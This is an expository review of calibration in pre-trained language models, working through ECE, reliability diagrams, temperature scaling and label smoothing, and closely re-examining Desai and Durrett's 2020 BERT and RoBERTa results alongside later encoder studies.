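# Calibration and Uncertainty in Pre-trained Language Models Before Alignment: From Desai and Durrett to the Comparison with Aligned Models

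## What calibration measures, and which models count as unaligned

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. It is calibrated when those probabilities match how often its answers are right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Users can then use the confidence to decide which answers to check.

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, they train a neural network on a large body of text to predict missing or following words. In alignment training, they adjust it to follow instructions and produce replies that people prefer. Since 2020, researchers have asked whether models are calibrated before alignment training and how that training affects their calibration. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, found two pre-trained models calibrated on data like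 their training data. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020, cited in later work as 2021), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, found three others poorly calibrated. These findings can both be right because the two groups tested different kinds of model and used different probabilities to measure confidence.

### From token probabilities to a confidence

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. To write text, the software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole answer is the product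 of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 has probability 0.36.

A language model assigns probabilities to strings of text. Confidence is the probability that a model, or a method applied to it, gives to its own answer being right. There are several ways to derive confidence from text probabilities. The simplest works for multiple-choice questions with lettered options, where the answer is a single token and the model's probability for "B" can serve as its confidence in option B. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) measured confidence this way in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*.

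When the candidate answers have several tokens, Jiang and colleagues divide each candidate's product by the sum of the products for all candidates. If one candidate has probability 0.06 and the only other has 0.02, the confidence in the first is 0.75, even though the model puts 92% of its probability on strings outside the list. Long answers also get small products merely because they are long. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a common correction, which raises the product to the power of one over the number of tokens. The three-token answer above then scores about 0.71 instead of 0.36. The corrected score is useful for ranking answers of different lengths, but it is no longer the probability of the answer, and it need not match the share of answers that are right.

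Confidence is also harder to measure when a model answers in free text, because its probability is split among strings that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris" when the question is the capital of France. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sample many answers to each question, group them by meaning and take the share of the largest group as the confidence. Semantic calibration is the calibration of this number. Another method is to prompt the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which is called verbalised confidence.

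*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes that the same model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated verbalised confidence, or the reverse. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) adds that studies comparing the two have reached opposite conclusions, and that which one does better can change with the measurement method, even when the answers stay the same. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which probability it refers to.

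### Calibration, the reliability diagram and ECE

The standard formal definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p.

If a model is calibrated, we expect 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 to be right. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions. As Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, a single answer is either right or wrong, so a confidence of 0.7 always differs from the outcome by 0.3 or 0.7. Calibration also depends on the set of questions, so a model calibrated on trivia may be overconfident on mathematics.

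Few predictions share exactly the same confidence, so researchers group them into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal; points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few predictions.

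Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number by weighting each bin's gap by its size:

ECE = Σ (number in bin / total number) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|.

For example, suppose 100 answers fall into two bins. The first bin holds 60 answers with a mean confidence of 0.9, and 45 of them are right, so its accuracy is 0.75 and its gap is 15 points. The second holds 40 answers with a mean confidence of 0.6, and 24 of them are right, so its accuracy is 0.6 and its gap is zero. The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points.

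ECE depends on how the answers are binned. Suppose that 33 of the 40 less confident answers had been right. Their accuracy would be 82.5%, the model would be underconfident on them by 22.5 points, and the ECE would rise to 18. With all 100 answers in one bin, however, mean confidence and accuracy would both be 78%, and the ECE would be zero because errors in opposite directions cancel. Narrow bins avoid this but add noise. For a perfectly calibrated model at confidence 0.7, a bin of ten answers shows an average gap of about 11 points, against roughly 1 point for a bin of a thousand. Because ECE uses absolute gaps, this noise biases it upward.

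Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, each covering the same range of confidence. According to Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, neural networks tend to be very confident, so most of their predictions land in the top one or two bins, which almost entirely determine the score. Equal-count bins, which each hold the same number of predictions, spread the data out, and Nixon and colleagues found that they kept rankings of recalibration methods more stable when the number of bins changed. Equal-count bins do not remove the problem, however. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared image classifiers of one family and found that more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins. An ECE of 3 in one paper and 5 in another is therefore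 weak evidence of a difference between two models unless the binning matches.

Papers also differ in which probabilities they score. Suppose a model gives four options 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04. Standard ECE uses only the 0.70 and whether the top answer was right. The alternative is to score every candidate, which also tests whether options given a probability of 0.20 are right a fifth of the time. This is stricter in principle, since a model can be calibrated on its top answers but not on its second choices. In practice it can make a model look better calibrated because, as Nixon and colleagues observe, most probabilities are close to zero when there are many options, and these easy predictions can dominate the average. Kadavath and colleagues include all candidates in their calibration charts but only the most likely one in their ECE, which uses ten equal-count bins.

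### Why a calibrated model can be useless

A model that is right 69% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.69 to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *JUCAL* (2026) describes how replacing each top probability with the average accuracy eliminates any classifier's ECE but also removes all the information about individual cases. Calibration is also separate from accuracy, because a model that is right 30% of the time can be perfectly calibrated if its confidences are correspondingly low.

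Two other measures catch what ECE misses. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for a model whose confidence carries no information and 1 for perfect separation. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so it is blind to calibration. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and always saying 0.5 earns 0.25. (Some authors sum over every option instead, which changes the scale.)

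The 100 answers of the first example, 69 of them right, show how the three measures divide the work.

| Confidence given | ECE (points) | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for 60 answers, 0.6 for 40 | 9 | 0.58 | 0.222 |
| The same, with 0.9 corrected to 0.75 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.209 |
| 0.69 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.214 |

ECE cannot separate the second row from the third, and AUROC cannot separate the first from the second. The Brier score separates all three because it combines both properties. It equals a calibration term, minus a term for how far each group's accuracy is from the overall accuracy, plus a term for the uncertainty of the data. For the first row, that is 0.0135 − 0.0054 + 0.2139. A single Brier score does not show which property is at fault, so careful studies report it alongside ECE or AUROC.

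### Temperature scaling and proper losses

The correction in the second row of the table is an example of recalibration, which changes the confidences and leaves the model alone. The usual method is temperature scaling. It divides every logit by one positive number T before the softmax:

p(k) = exp(z(k)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where z(k) is the logit of option k and the sum runs over all options. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1. At T = 2 they give 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A higher temperature flattens the distribution and a lower one sharpens it, but the option with the largest logit stays on top, so accuracy does not change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property. They also show that log-probabilities can take the place of logits with the same result, which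 helps when only the probabilities are available.

Researchers fit T on labelled examples that the model did not train on. Overfitting is unlikely with only one number to fit, but if the set is very small and the model makes no mistakes on it, T will fall towards zero and the model will become more confident. A single T also moves all top confidences in the same direction, so it can correct a model that is overconfident throughout but not fully correct one that is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others.

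One chooses T by minimising cross-entropy, the loss used to train most classifiers and language models. For each example, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct outcome. Cross-entropy is a proper loss, which means its expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probabilities. If option A is correct for 70% of the questions a model cannot tell apart, and option B for the other 30%, a model that gives A the probability q has an expected loss of −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). This is about 0.76 at q = 0.9, 0.69 at q = 0.5, and 0.61 at its minimum, q = 0.7. Raising q above 0.7 adds more to the expected loss from the cases where B is correct than it removes from the cases where A is correct. Accuracy, by contrast, is the same whether q is 0.51 or 0.99, because A is the best guess either way.

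This suggests that a network trained with cross-entropy may be calibrated, but does not ensure it. Minderer and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds at the minimum of the loss with unlimited data, whereas a real network sees a finite training set and can fit it too closely. A language model's loss also scores the next token, while the user cares about the meaning of the answer. Attempts to connect the two in theory came much later than the first experiments.

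### The expectation from image classifiers

Guo and colleagues compared LeNet-5, a five-layer image classifier from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate but overconfident, with an ECE of 16.5 points against 4.9 for LeNet-5. Most of the other networks they trained, including several text classifiers, had an ECE between 4 and 10 points. ECE grew as they made networks deeper or wider. Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's ECE to 1.3 points, so most of its miscalibration came from its overall level of confidence.

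Guo and colleagues' explanation fits the reasoning about proper losses. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the training loss by becoming more confident about them. That extra confidence has no basis on new data. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss got worse, so the network's probabilities deteriorated even as its accuracy improved. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved a cause, but many readers concluded that larger and more accurate networks are more overconfident. Pre-trained language models were larger and more accurate than their predecessors, so by this reasoning they should have been badly calibrated. The first language studies reported their results against that expectation.

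The rule has since weakened even for images. Minderer and colleagues tested 180 models and found that several recent families, including the Vision Transformer, were both accurate and well calibrated. More pre-training data did not explain this, since one model's ECE after temperature scaling stayed between 1.8 and 1.9 points as its pre-training set grew from 1.3 million to 300 million images. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) then found newer classifiers that were underconfident rather than overconfident. ConvNeXt, one of the most accurate, had an ECE of 9.4 points because of underconfidence, and temperature scaling cut this to 1.6. Size and accuracy alone are poor guides to calibration, and the details of training seem to matter more.

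### Three kinds of "pre-trained" model

The language literature applies the word "pre-trained" to at least three kinds of system, none of them aligned.

One kind of model counted as unaligned is an encoder with a classifier on top. An encoder such as BERT turns a text into a list of numbers that represent it. Researchers add a small output layer for a task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and train the whole network on labelled examples. Desai and Durrett tested models of this kind. The confidence is the softmax probability of a task label, which exists only because of the task training, so its calibration reflects both pre-training and task training.

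Jiang and colleagues studied generators fine-tuned on question answering, which write an answer token by token. They measured confidence as the probability of the answer's text, normalised over the candidate answers. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct answer without comparing it directly with the other candidates, so there was less reason to expect the normalised probability to be calibrated.

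A base model has been trained only to predict text. Researchers prompt it with a question, perhaps after a few worked examples, and read the probabilities it assigns to what comes next. Kadavath and colleagues call such systems pure language models and tested four, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Only a base model's measured confidence comes from pre-training alone, though the format of the prompt still affects it.

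Citations can blur this distinction. Nakkiran and colleagues cite Desai and Durrett as evidence that base models are calibrated on the next token. But Desai and Durrett measured the calibration of task-label probabilities, in models trained on thousands of labelled examples. Their result is compatible with the claim about base models but does little to support it.

### What alignment training adds

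All three differ from an aligned model, which has had further training to follow instructions in general or to satisfy human preferences. This training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses. The loss is normally still cross-entropy on the next token. SFT differs from task fine-tuning in its data, which covers many kinds of instructions instead of the labels of one task.

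SFT only teaches a model to imitate the demonstrations it is given, and *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) gives their uneven quality as one reason for training beyond SFT. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and mark the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these judgements, and then adjust the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons but, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, trains the language model on them directly, without a separate reward model.

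The important change for calibration is in the training objective. In the earlier example, A is correct 70% of the time. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a model that answers A with probability q and B otherwise earns 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) on average, which is highest at q = 1. Cross-entropy, by contrast, is minimised at q = 0.7. Real preference training is less extreme, because developers usually penalise the model for drifting far from its starting point and because human raters do not reward correctness alone. How far the probabilities move has to be measured.

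## Desai and Durrett (2020): BERT and RoBERTa fine-tuned as classifiers

Desai and Durrett (EMNLP 2020) found that fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa both had an ECE below 3 points on test data resembling their training data. This was unexpected because results from image classifiers had suggested that large, accurate networks would be overconfident, and BERT and RoBERTa, with 110 million parameters each, were far larger than earlier classifiers for the same tasks. Results on data from other sources were mixed.

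### Models, tasks and measurements

During pre-training, BERT learns to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. RoBERTa has the same architecture but trained for longer and on more text. Desai and Durrett compared the two with Decomposable Attention (DA, 382,000 parameters) and the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM, 4 million), older networks without such pre-training. DA and ESIM start from GloVe vectors, ready-made numerical representations of single words, and learn everything else from the task's labelled examples.

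Desai and Durrett tested the classifiers on three tasks, each with an in-domain test and a harder out-of-domain one. In natural language inference, the classifier decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. The training pairs came from SNLI and the out-of-domain pairs from MNLI, which covers several kinds of text. In paraphrase detection, the classifier decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. The training data were Quora Question Pairs (QQP), from the question-and-answer website Quora, and the out-of-domain test was TwitterPPDB, in which two tweets count as paraphrases if they share a link. The third task was to pick the most plausible of four continuations of a short description, with SWAG for training and HellaSWAG as the out-of-domain test.

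HellaSWAG is a harsher test than an ordinary change of data source, because Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, built it to fool BERT. They generated wrong endings with a language model, then, over many rounds, trained a large BERT to detect them and replaced the ones it detected easily. People choose the right ending about 96% of the time. A large BERT trained on SWAG did so 34.6% of the time, where guessing gives 25%.

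The fine-tuned network computes one logit per label for the first two tasks and one per ending for the third, where the softmax runs over the four endings. The confidence is the largest softmax probability. Desai and Durrett trained BERT and RoBERTa for at most three passes over the in-domain examples and never trained on the out-of-domain sets. They split each dataset's development set in half, tuning on one half and testing on the other. The test halves held between 4,907 and 20,217 examples. They computed ECE with ten bins and averaged it over five runs with different random starts.

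### Results without correction

Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, then ECE in points.

| Trained on → tested on | DA | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → SNLI | 84.6 / 1.02 | 88.3 / 1.33 | 90.0 / 2.54 | 91.2 / 1.93 |
| SNLI → MNLI | 57.1 / 8.79 | 60.9 / 12.78 | 73.5 / 7.03 | 78.8 / 3.62 |
| QQP → QQP | 85.9 / 3.37 | 87.8 / 3.65 | 90.3 / 2.71 | 91.1 / 2.33 |
| QQP → TwitterPPDB | 83.4 / 9.79 | 84.0 / 8.38 | 87.6 / 8.51 | 86.7 / 9.55 |
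| SWAG → SWAG | 46.8 / 5.98 | 52.1 / 7.01 | 79.4 / 2.49 | 82.5 / 1.76 |
| SWAG → HellaSWAG | 32.5 / 40.37 | 32.1 / 19.57 | 34.5 / 12.62 | 41.7 / 11.93 |

In-domain, the two older networks follow the pattern Guo and colleagues found in images. ESIM is larger and more accurate than DA but worse calibrated on all three tasks. BERT and RoBERTa are many times larger still and more accurate, yet they have a lower ECE than either older network on QQP and SWAG.

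On SNLI, however, both older networks are better calibrated than BERT and RoBERTa, and DA has the lowest ECE of the four at 1.02. The difference is small in practice. With about 5,000 test pairs and ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show an ECE of roughly half a point to a point from noise alone, so DA is close to that level and RoBERTa is about a point above it.

The abstract's claim that pre-trained models can have up to 3.5 times less calibration error out-of-domain comes from MNLI, the most favourable comparison with ESIM, where RoBERTa's ECE is 3.62 and ESIM's is 12.78. On HellaSWAG, ESIM's ECE is 1.6 times RoBERTa's, and on TwitterPPDB, ESIM's ECE of 8.38 is lower than both BERT's (8.51) and RoBERTa's (9.55).

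Part of the advantage on MNLI probably comes from accuracy. ESIM loses 27 points of accuracy between SNLI and MNLI while RoBERTa loses 12, so ESIM's confidence must fall further to stay calibrated. But accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because RoBERTa loses only 4 points between QQP and TwitterPPDB, yet its ECE is far higher on TwitterPPDB than on MNLI. A shared link is also a different criterion for a paraphrase from the one used for the Quora labels, so the meaning of the label may have changed along with the text.

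Both pre-trained models have an ECE near 12 on HellaSWAG, but their confidence was lower on this harder data. Average confidence and average accuracy can never differ by more than the ECE, so RoBERTa's average confidence was at least 80.7% on SWAG and at most 53.6% on HellaSWAG. It fell by at least 27 points, but not enough to match the 41-point fall in accuracy.

Even the figure of 12 depends on which half of HellaSWAG is used. In an appendix, Desai and Durrett give results for the halves they had kept for tuning, where BERT's ECE on HellaSWAG is 2.24 and RoBERTa's is 5.71. RoBERTa's accuracy there is 59.0%, against 41.7% on the test half. Random halves of about 5,000 examples would rarely differ in accuracy by more than two or three points, so these two must contain different material. According to Zellers and colleagues, about a third of these examples come from video captions, like those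 in SWAG, and the rest come from the how-to website WikiHow, where their SWAG-trained BERT scored only 28%. Desai and Durrett don't explain the difference between the halves, but a split that followed the order of the file could have put most of the captions in one half.

The in-domain finding holds up better. On the tuning halves, the two pre-trained models have ECEs between 1.18 and 4.68 across the three tasks, somewhat worse than on the test halves but still low.

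### How label smoothing works

Desai and Durrett then tried two corrections: temperature scaling, with T fitted on the in-domain tuning half, and label smoothing, which changes the training itself.

In ordinary training, the target for an example whose first label is correct is [1, 0, 0], which rewards ever higher confidence in that label. Label smoothing takes a share α of the target away from the correct label and divides it equally among the others. With three labels and α = 0.1, the value Desai and Durrett used, the target becomes [0.9, 0.05, 0.05], and the loss is

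−0.9 log q₁ − 0.05 log q₂ − 0.05 log q₃,

where q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the network's probabilities for the three labels. The loss is about 0.39 when these equal the target. It rises to 0.43 at [0.8, 0.1, 0.1] and to 0.54 at [0.99, 0.005, 0.005], so training now penalises a network that is too sure of the correct label.

With label smoothing, cross-entropy is still a proper loss, but for the smoothed targets. If a label is correct with probability p, its smoothed target averages 0.9p + 0.05(1 − p), or 0.05 + 0.85p. A network that fitted these targets perfectly would output that number instead of p. At an accuracy of 91%, about RoBERTa's on SNLI, its average confidence would be 82 or 83%, nearly 9 points too low. Smoothing therefore makes a well-calibrated classifier underconfident on data like the training data.

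### The trade-off between in-domain and out-of-domain calibration

Desai and Durrett's results for RoBERTa show both sides of this. All figures are ECE in points, and "scaled" means after temperature scaling.

| RoBERTa tested on | Ordinary training | Ordinary, scaled | Smoothed | Smoothed, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1.93 | 0.84 | 6.38 | 8.70 |
| QQP | 2.33 | 0.88 | 6.11 | 8.69 |
| SWAG | 1.76 | 0.76 | 8.81 | 11.4 |
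| MNLI | 3.62 | 1.46 | 4.50 | 5.93 |
| TwitterPPDB | 9.55 | 7.86 | 8.91 | 5.31 |
| HellaSWAG | 11.93 | 11.22 | 2.14 | 2.23 |

In-domain, temperature scaling lowers RoBERTa's ECE to between 0.76 and 0.88 and BERT's to between 0.85 and 1.14. Label smoothing raises RoBERTa's average in-domain ECE over the three tasks from 2.0 to 7.1 but lowers its out-of-domain average from 8.4 to 5.2, mostly because its ECE on HellaSWAG falls from 11.93 to 2.14. Label smoothing also raises BERT's average ECE in-domain and lowers it out-of-domain.

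Label smoothing lowers a network's confidence on all data and does not help it recognise unfamiliar data. On the HellaSWAG test half, RoBERTa was overconfident by about the amount that smoothing removed. Users cannot tell beforehand whether that amount will be right for new data unless they know how far it will differ from the training data.

Desai and Durrett conclude that smoothing is generally more effective out-of-domain. Their results support this when smoothing is compared with an uncorrected model, except for RoBERTa on MNLI. The evidence that it beats temperature scaling, which needs no retraining, is weaker. Smoothing alone has a clearly lower ECE than ordinary training plus temperature scaling on HellaSWAG, but on the other two datasets it does better only for BERT on TwitterPPDB (6.30 against 7.15). The case for smoothing over temperature scaling therefore rests largely on one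 half of HellaSWAG, an adversarial dataset. On the other half, ordinary BERT already had an ECE of 2.24 and little excess confidence to remove.

Dan and Roth (2021), in *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*, repeated two of the three domain shifts, omitting HellaSWAG, with the same size of BERT and reached similar numbers. On MNLI, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 7.25 to 4.06, while smoothing cut it to 4.98. On TwitterPPDB, where the uncorrected ECE was 7.59, the two methods gave nearly the same ECE, 7.09 and 7.06. They also reported the accuracy of the smoothed models, which Desai and Durrett had left out. With smoothing, BERT's accuracy rose slightly on both out-of-domain sets.

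It is hard to explain why temperature scaling made the smoothed models' calibration worse on all three in-domain tests. Smoothed models are underconfident in-domain, which a temperature below 1 should correct. Desai and Durrett searched values from 0.01 to 5, including 1, which leaves a model unchanged. After scaling, RoBERTa's ECE on SNLI was 8.70, almost exactly the error of a network that fits the smoothed targets perfectly. Perhaps they fitted the temperature to the smoothed targets instead of the real labels, although the match is poorer on SWAG. These figures are weak evidence that label smoothing and temperature scaling cannot work together.

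Desai and Durrett also did not tune the smoothing strength, or any other training setting apart from stopping early. Park and Caragea (2022), in *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup*, treat the strength as adjustable and give the example α = 0.001, a hundredth of Desai and Durrett's value. A weaker setting would do less damage in-domain but remove less overconfidence elsewhere.

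In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Lu, Huang and Zeng (2025) later applied smoothing to alignment training, using it while training large language models to follow instructions. They tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Smoothing reduced calibration error with almost no effect on accuracy, though the benefit shrank as the size of the Llama 3 models fell from 8 billion parameters to 3 billion and 1 billion. They treat the instruction data as in-domain and the exam as out-of-domain, so the benefit appears where one would expect it from Desai and Durrett's results. The two papers define smoothing strength differently. Lu and colleagues spread the probability removed from the correct label over all labels, including the correct one, so with three labels a strength of 0.1 gives a target of about [0.93, 0.03, 0.03].

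### The fitted temperatures

Desai and Durrett list a best temperature for each model on each dataset, for ordinary training without smoothing.

| Dataset | Best T for BERT | Best T for RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| QQP (in-domain) | 1.34 | 1.39 |
| SWAG (in-domain) | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| MNLI (out-of-domain) | 1.41 | 1.25 |
| TwitterPPDB (out-of-domain) | 2.91 | 2.79 |
| HellaSWAG (out-of-domain) | 3.61 | 2.77 |

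The in-domain temperatures are close to 1, and all but one are above it, so the classifiers were mostly a little overconfident before correction. The out-of-domain temperatures are higher, and Desai and Durrett suggest that the best temperature may increase with the distance between the training and test data.

The out-of-domain results in the previous table do not use these higher values. Desai and Durrett describe fitting T on in-domain data and applying it to both tests, which would give each model one temperature per task. The separate values for MNLI, TwitterPPDB and HellaSWAG appear to come from fitting T again on the out-of-domain data. BERT's HellaSWAG result supports this reading, because scaling moved its ECE only from 12.62 to 12.83, which is consistent with the SWAG temperature of 0.99. Dividing every logit by 3.61 would have changed the ECE much more. The out-of-domain fit may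 even have used the test half, because BERT was already close to calibrated on the tuning half and needed no such correction.

The out-of-domain temperatures therefore show how wrong the in-domain temperature was. Suppose BERT gives 0.95 to the label "paraphrase" for a pair of tweets. The temperature fitted to QQP reduces this to 0.90, while the one fitted to the tweets reduces it to 0.73. A user could find the better temperature with a modest sample of labelled tweets, but would otherwise have to use the one from QQP, which still left BERT with an ECE of 7.15 on TwitterPPDB.

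### What the study supports

The study gives good evidence that one can fine-tune a large pre-trained encoder into an accurate classifier without the severe overconfidence that Guo and colleagues found in their ResNet. It is less clear that pre-training is the reason, because BERT and RoBERTa also differ from DA and ESIM in architecture and size, and Desai and Durrett did not train a network of BERT's design from scratch for comparison.

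BERT and RoBERTa are more alike, since they share an architecture. RoBERTa, which had more extensive pre-training, has the lower ECE on all three in-domain tests. But the gaps are below one point, and the two models were also fine-tuned with different learning rates, batch sizes and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). On the tuning half of SWAG, BERT has the lower ECE, at 2.51 compared with 3.02 for RoBERTa. Later tests of more encoders are better evidence of what pre-training contributes.

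Desai and Durrett also report no AUROC or Brier score, so they do not show how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. This matters most on HellaSWAG, where smoothed RoBERTa's calibration error of 2.14 may partly come from giving nearly every answer a confidence close to the model's overall accuracy.

The study's largest limitation is that it measures only the probabilities of task labels, from networks trained on 73,547 to 549,368 labelled examples of the task. Desai and Durrett did not measure the probabilities that BERT and RoBERTa give to hidden words, which pre-training produces directly. Their result therefore leaves open whether a language model's own probabilities for text match how often that text is right.

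Like Nakkiran and colleagues, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) cite the study for the broader claim that pre-trained language models can make well-calibrated predictions. Their paper, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, cites it together with Kadavath and colleagues, although only Kadavath and colleagues had tested base models. By contrast, Park and Caragea cite the study as showing that smoothing and temperature scaling can correct pre-trained models that "are often miscalibrated". Desai and Durrett's tables support both descriptions, the first in the in-domain rows and the second in the results for TwitterPPDB and HellaSWAG.

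## Later tests of fine-tuned encoders

Others reproduced Desai and Durrett's in-domain result with the same model and tasks, but it did not hold for every task and training procedure. Later studies varied the encoder, its size, the training loss and the method of correcting confidence. Like Desai and Durrett, they tested models fine-tuned for a task and measured the probability of a task label.

He, Chen and Zhu (2023) came closest to replicating Desai and Durrett's tests, in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the same datasets, with the same splits and number of bins. Its in-domain ECE was 2.21 on SNLI, 2.44 on QQP and 1.38 on SWAG, all within half a point of the original figures. Its out-of-domain ECE was 4.06 on MNLI, 10.09 on TwitterPPDB and 8.80 on HellaSWAG. The HellaSWAG figure was about three points lower than the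 original.

### Five encoders compared

In *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022) compared five encoders. BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa learn by predicting hidden words, XLNet predicts the words of a text in shuffled order, and ELECTRA learns to detect words that another network has replaced. The in-domain tests were IMDb film reviews (positive or negative), MNLI and SWAG. The out-of-domain tests were Yelp restaurant reviews, SNLI and HellaSWAG. For the inference task, this reversed Desai and Durrett's setup, which used SNLI in-domain and MNLI out-of-domain. Each result is an average over six runs.

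Every encoder had a higher ECE out-of-domain than in-domain. BERT was the worst calibrated in-domain on all three tasks, while ELECTRA had the lowest ECE, or close to it, in every test. The ranking was mostly the same across tasks and domains, except that XLNet's ECE rose the most out-of-domain. Xiao and colleagues give the ECEs only in charts, so the ranking is clearer than the sizes of the differences.

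Xiao and colleagues suggest that more pre-training text improves calibration, since BERT was pre-trained on 16 gigabytes and the others on 85 to 161. This is consistent with BERT ranking last, but it cannot explain why XLNet, ELECTRA and RoBERTa differ, because all three were pre-trained on 161 gigabytes. They lacked the resources to pre-train their own encoders, so they could not separate the effect of the amount of text from that of the training task.

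ELECTRA also had the smallest share of answer pairs in which a wrong answer had higher confidence than a right one. But this share is taken over all pairs, including those where both answers are right, so it equals a(1 − a)(1 − AUROC) for accuracy a if no confidences tie. With AUROC fixed at 0.8, the share falls from 3.2% to 1.8% as accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. ELECTRA was the most accurate encoder, which accounts for some of its lead.

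### Model size

Guo and colleagues had found that larger image classifiers were more overconfident. Dan and Roth tested whether the same was true within the BERT family, from a two-layer model with 4 million parameters to BERT-base with 110 million. They also tested ALBERT, which has the same depth and width as BERT-base but shares parameters between layers, so it has only 12 million. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, then ECE in points.

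| Model (layers / units per layer) | SNLI | SNLI → MNLI | QQP | QQP → TwitterPPDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (2 / 128) | 82.1 / 2.61 | 47.7 / 19.64 | 84.2 / 3.06 | 86.0 / 8.89 |
| Mini (4 / 256) | 86.7 / 3.64 | 56.6 / 15.61 | 88.3 / 2.79 | 86.3 / 10.03 |
| Small (4 / 512) | 87.2 / 3.63 | 57.6 / 14.55 | 88.6 / 3.87 | 86.9 / 9.01 |
| Medium (8 / 512) | 88.7 / 4.46 | 63.1 / 15.43 | 89.5 / 3.08 | 86.6 / 8.84 |
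| BERT-base (12 / 768) | 89.3 / 2.70 | 69.9 / 7.25 | 89.5 / 1.54 | 87.4 / 7.59 |
| ALBERT (12 / 768) | 89.1 / 0.86 | 67.1 / 8.36 | 89.0 / 1.03 | 86.9 / 8.05 |

In-domain, ECE does not rise steadily with size. The smallest and largest BERT models have almost the same ECE on SNLI, and the largest is the best calibrated of the BERT models on QQP. Dan and Roth conclude that small models are as well calibrated in-domain as BERT-base, and sometimes better, but some of the small models' good scores mean little. On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, the smallest model had the lowest ECE, 2.25, but its accuracy was 69.4%, about what it would get by calling every sentence grammatical.

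Larger models were better calibrated out-of-domain, mainly where they were also more accurate. From SNLI to MNLI, the smallest model's accuracy fell by 34 points and its ECE rose by 17, while BERT-base's accuracy fell by 19 points and its ECE rose by less than 5. On TwitterPPDB, where all six models were about equally accurate, their ECEs were within 2.5 points of each other.

Dan and Roth also fine-tuned BERT-base on TwitterPPDB itself, and its ECE there was still 5.73. Much of the error that looks like an effect of moving from Quora to Twitter may therefore come from the tweets and their link-based labels.

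Xiao and colleagues compared their five encoders with versions about three times as large. The large versions had slightly higher ECE in-domain on sentiment and inference, and lower ECE out-of-domain, which agrees with Dan and Roth. But on commonsense reasoning, the large versions were clearly better calibrated in-domain too. Xiao and colleagues interpreted this as greater awareness of uncertainty during reasoning.

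A simpler explanation comes from Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), who found in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models* that ECE fell with model size as long as accuracy was still improving substantially. Once accuracy levelled off, larger models only became more confident, and ECE rose. Base-size encoders have much room to improve on SWAG, where BERT scored 79.4% in Desai and Durrett's test, so the large versions may have gained enough accuracy to match their confidence.

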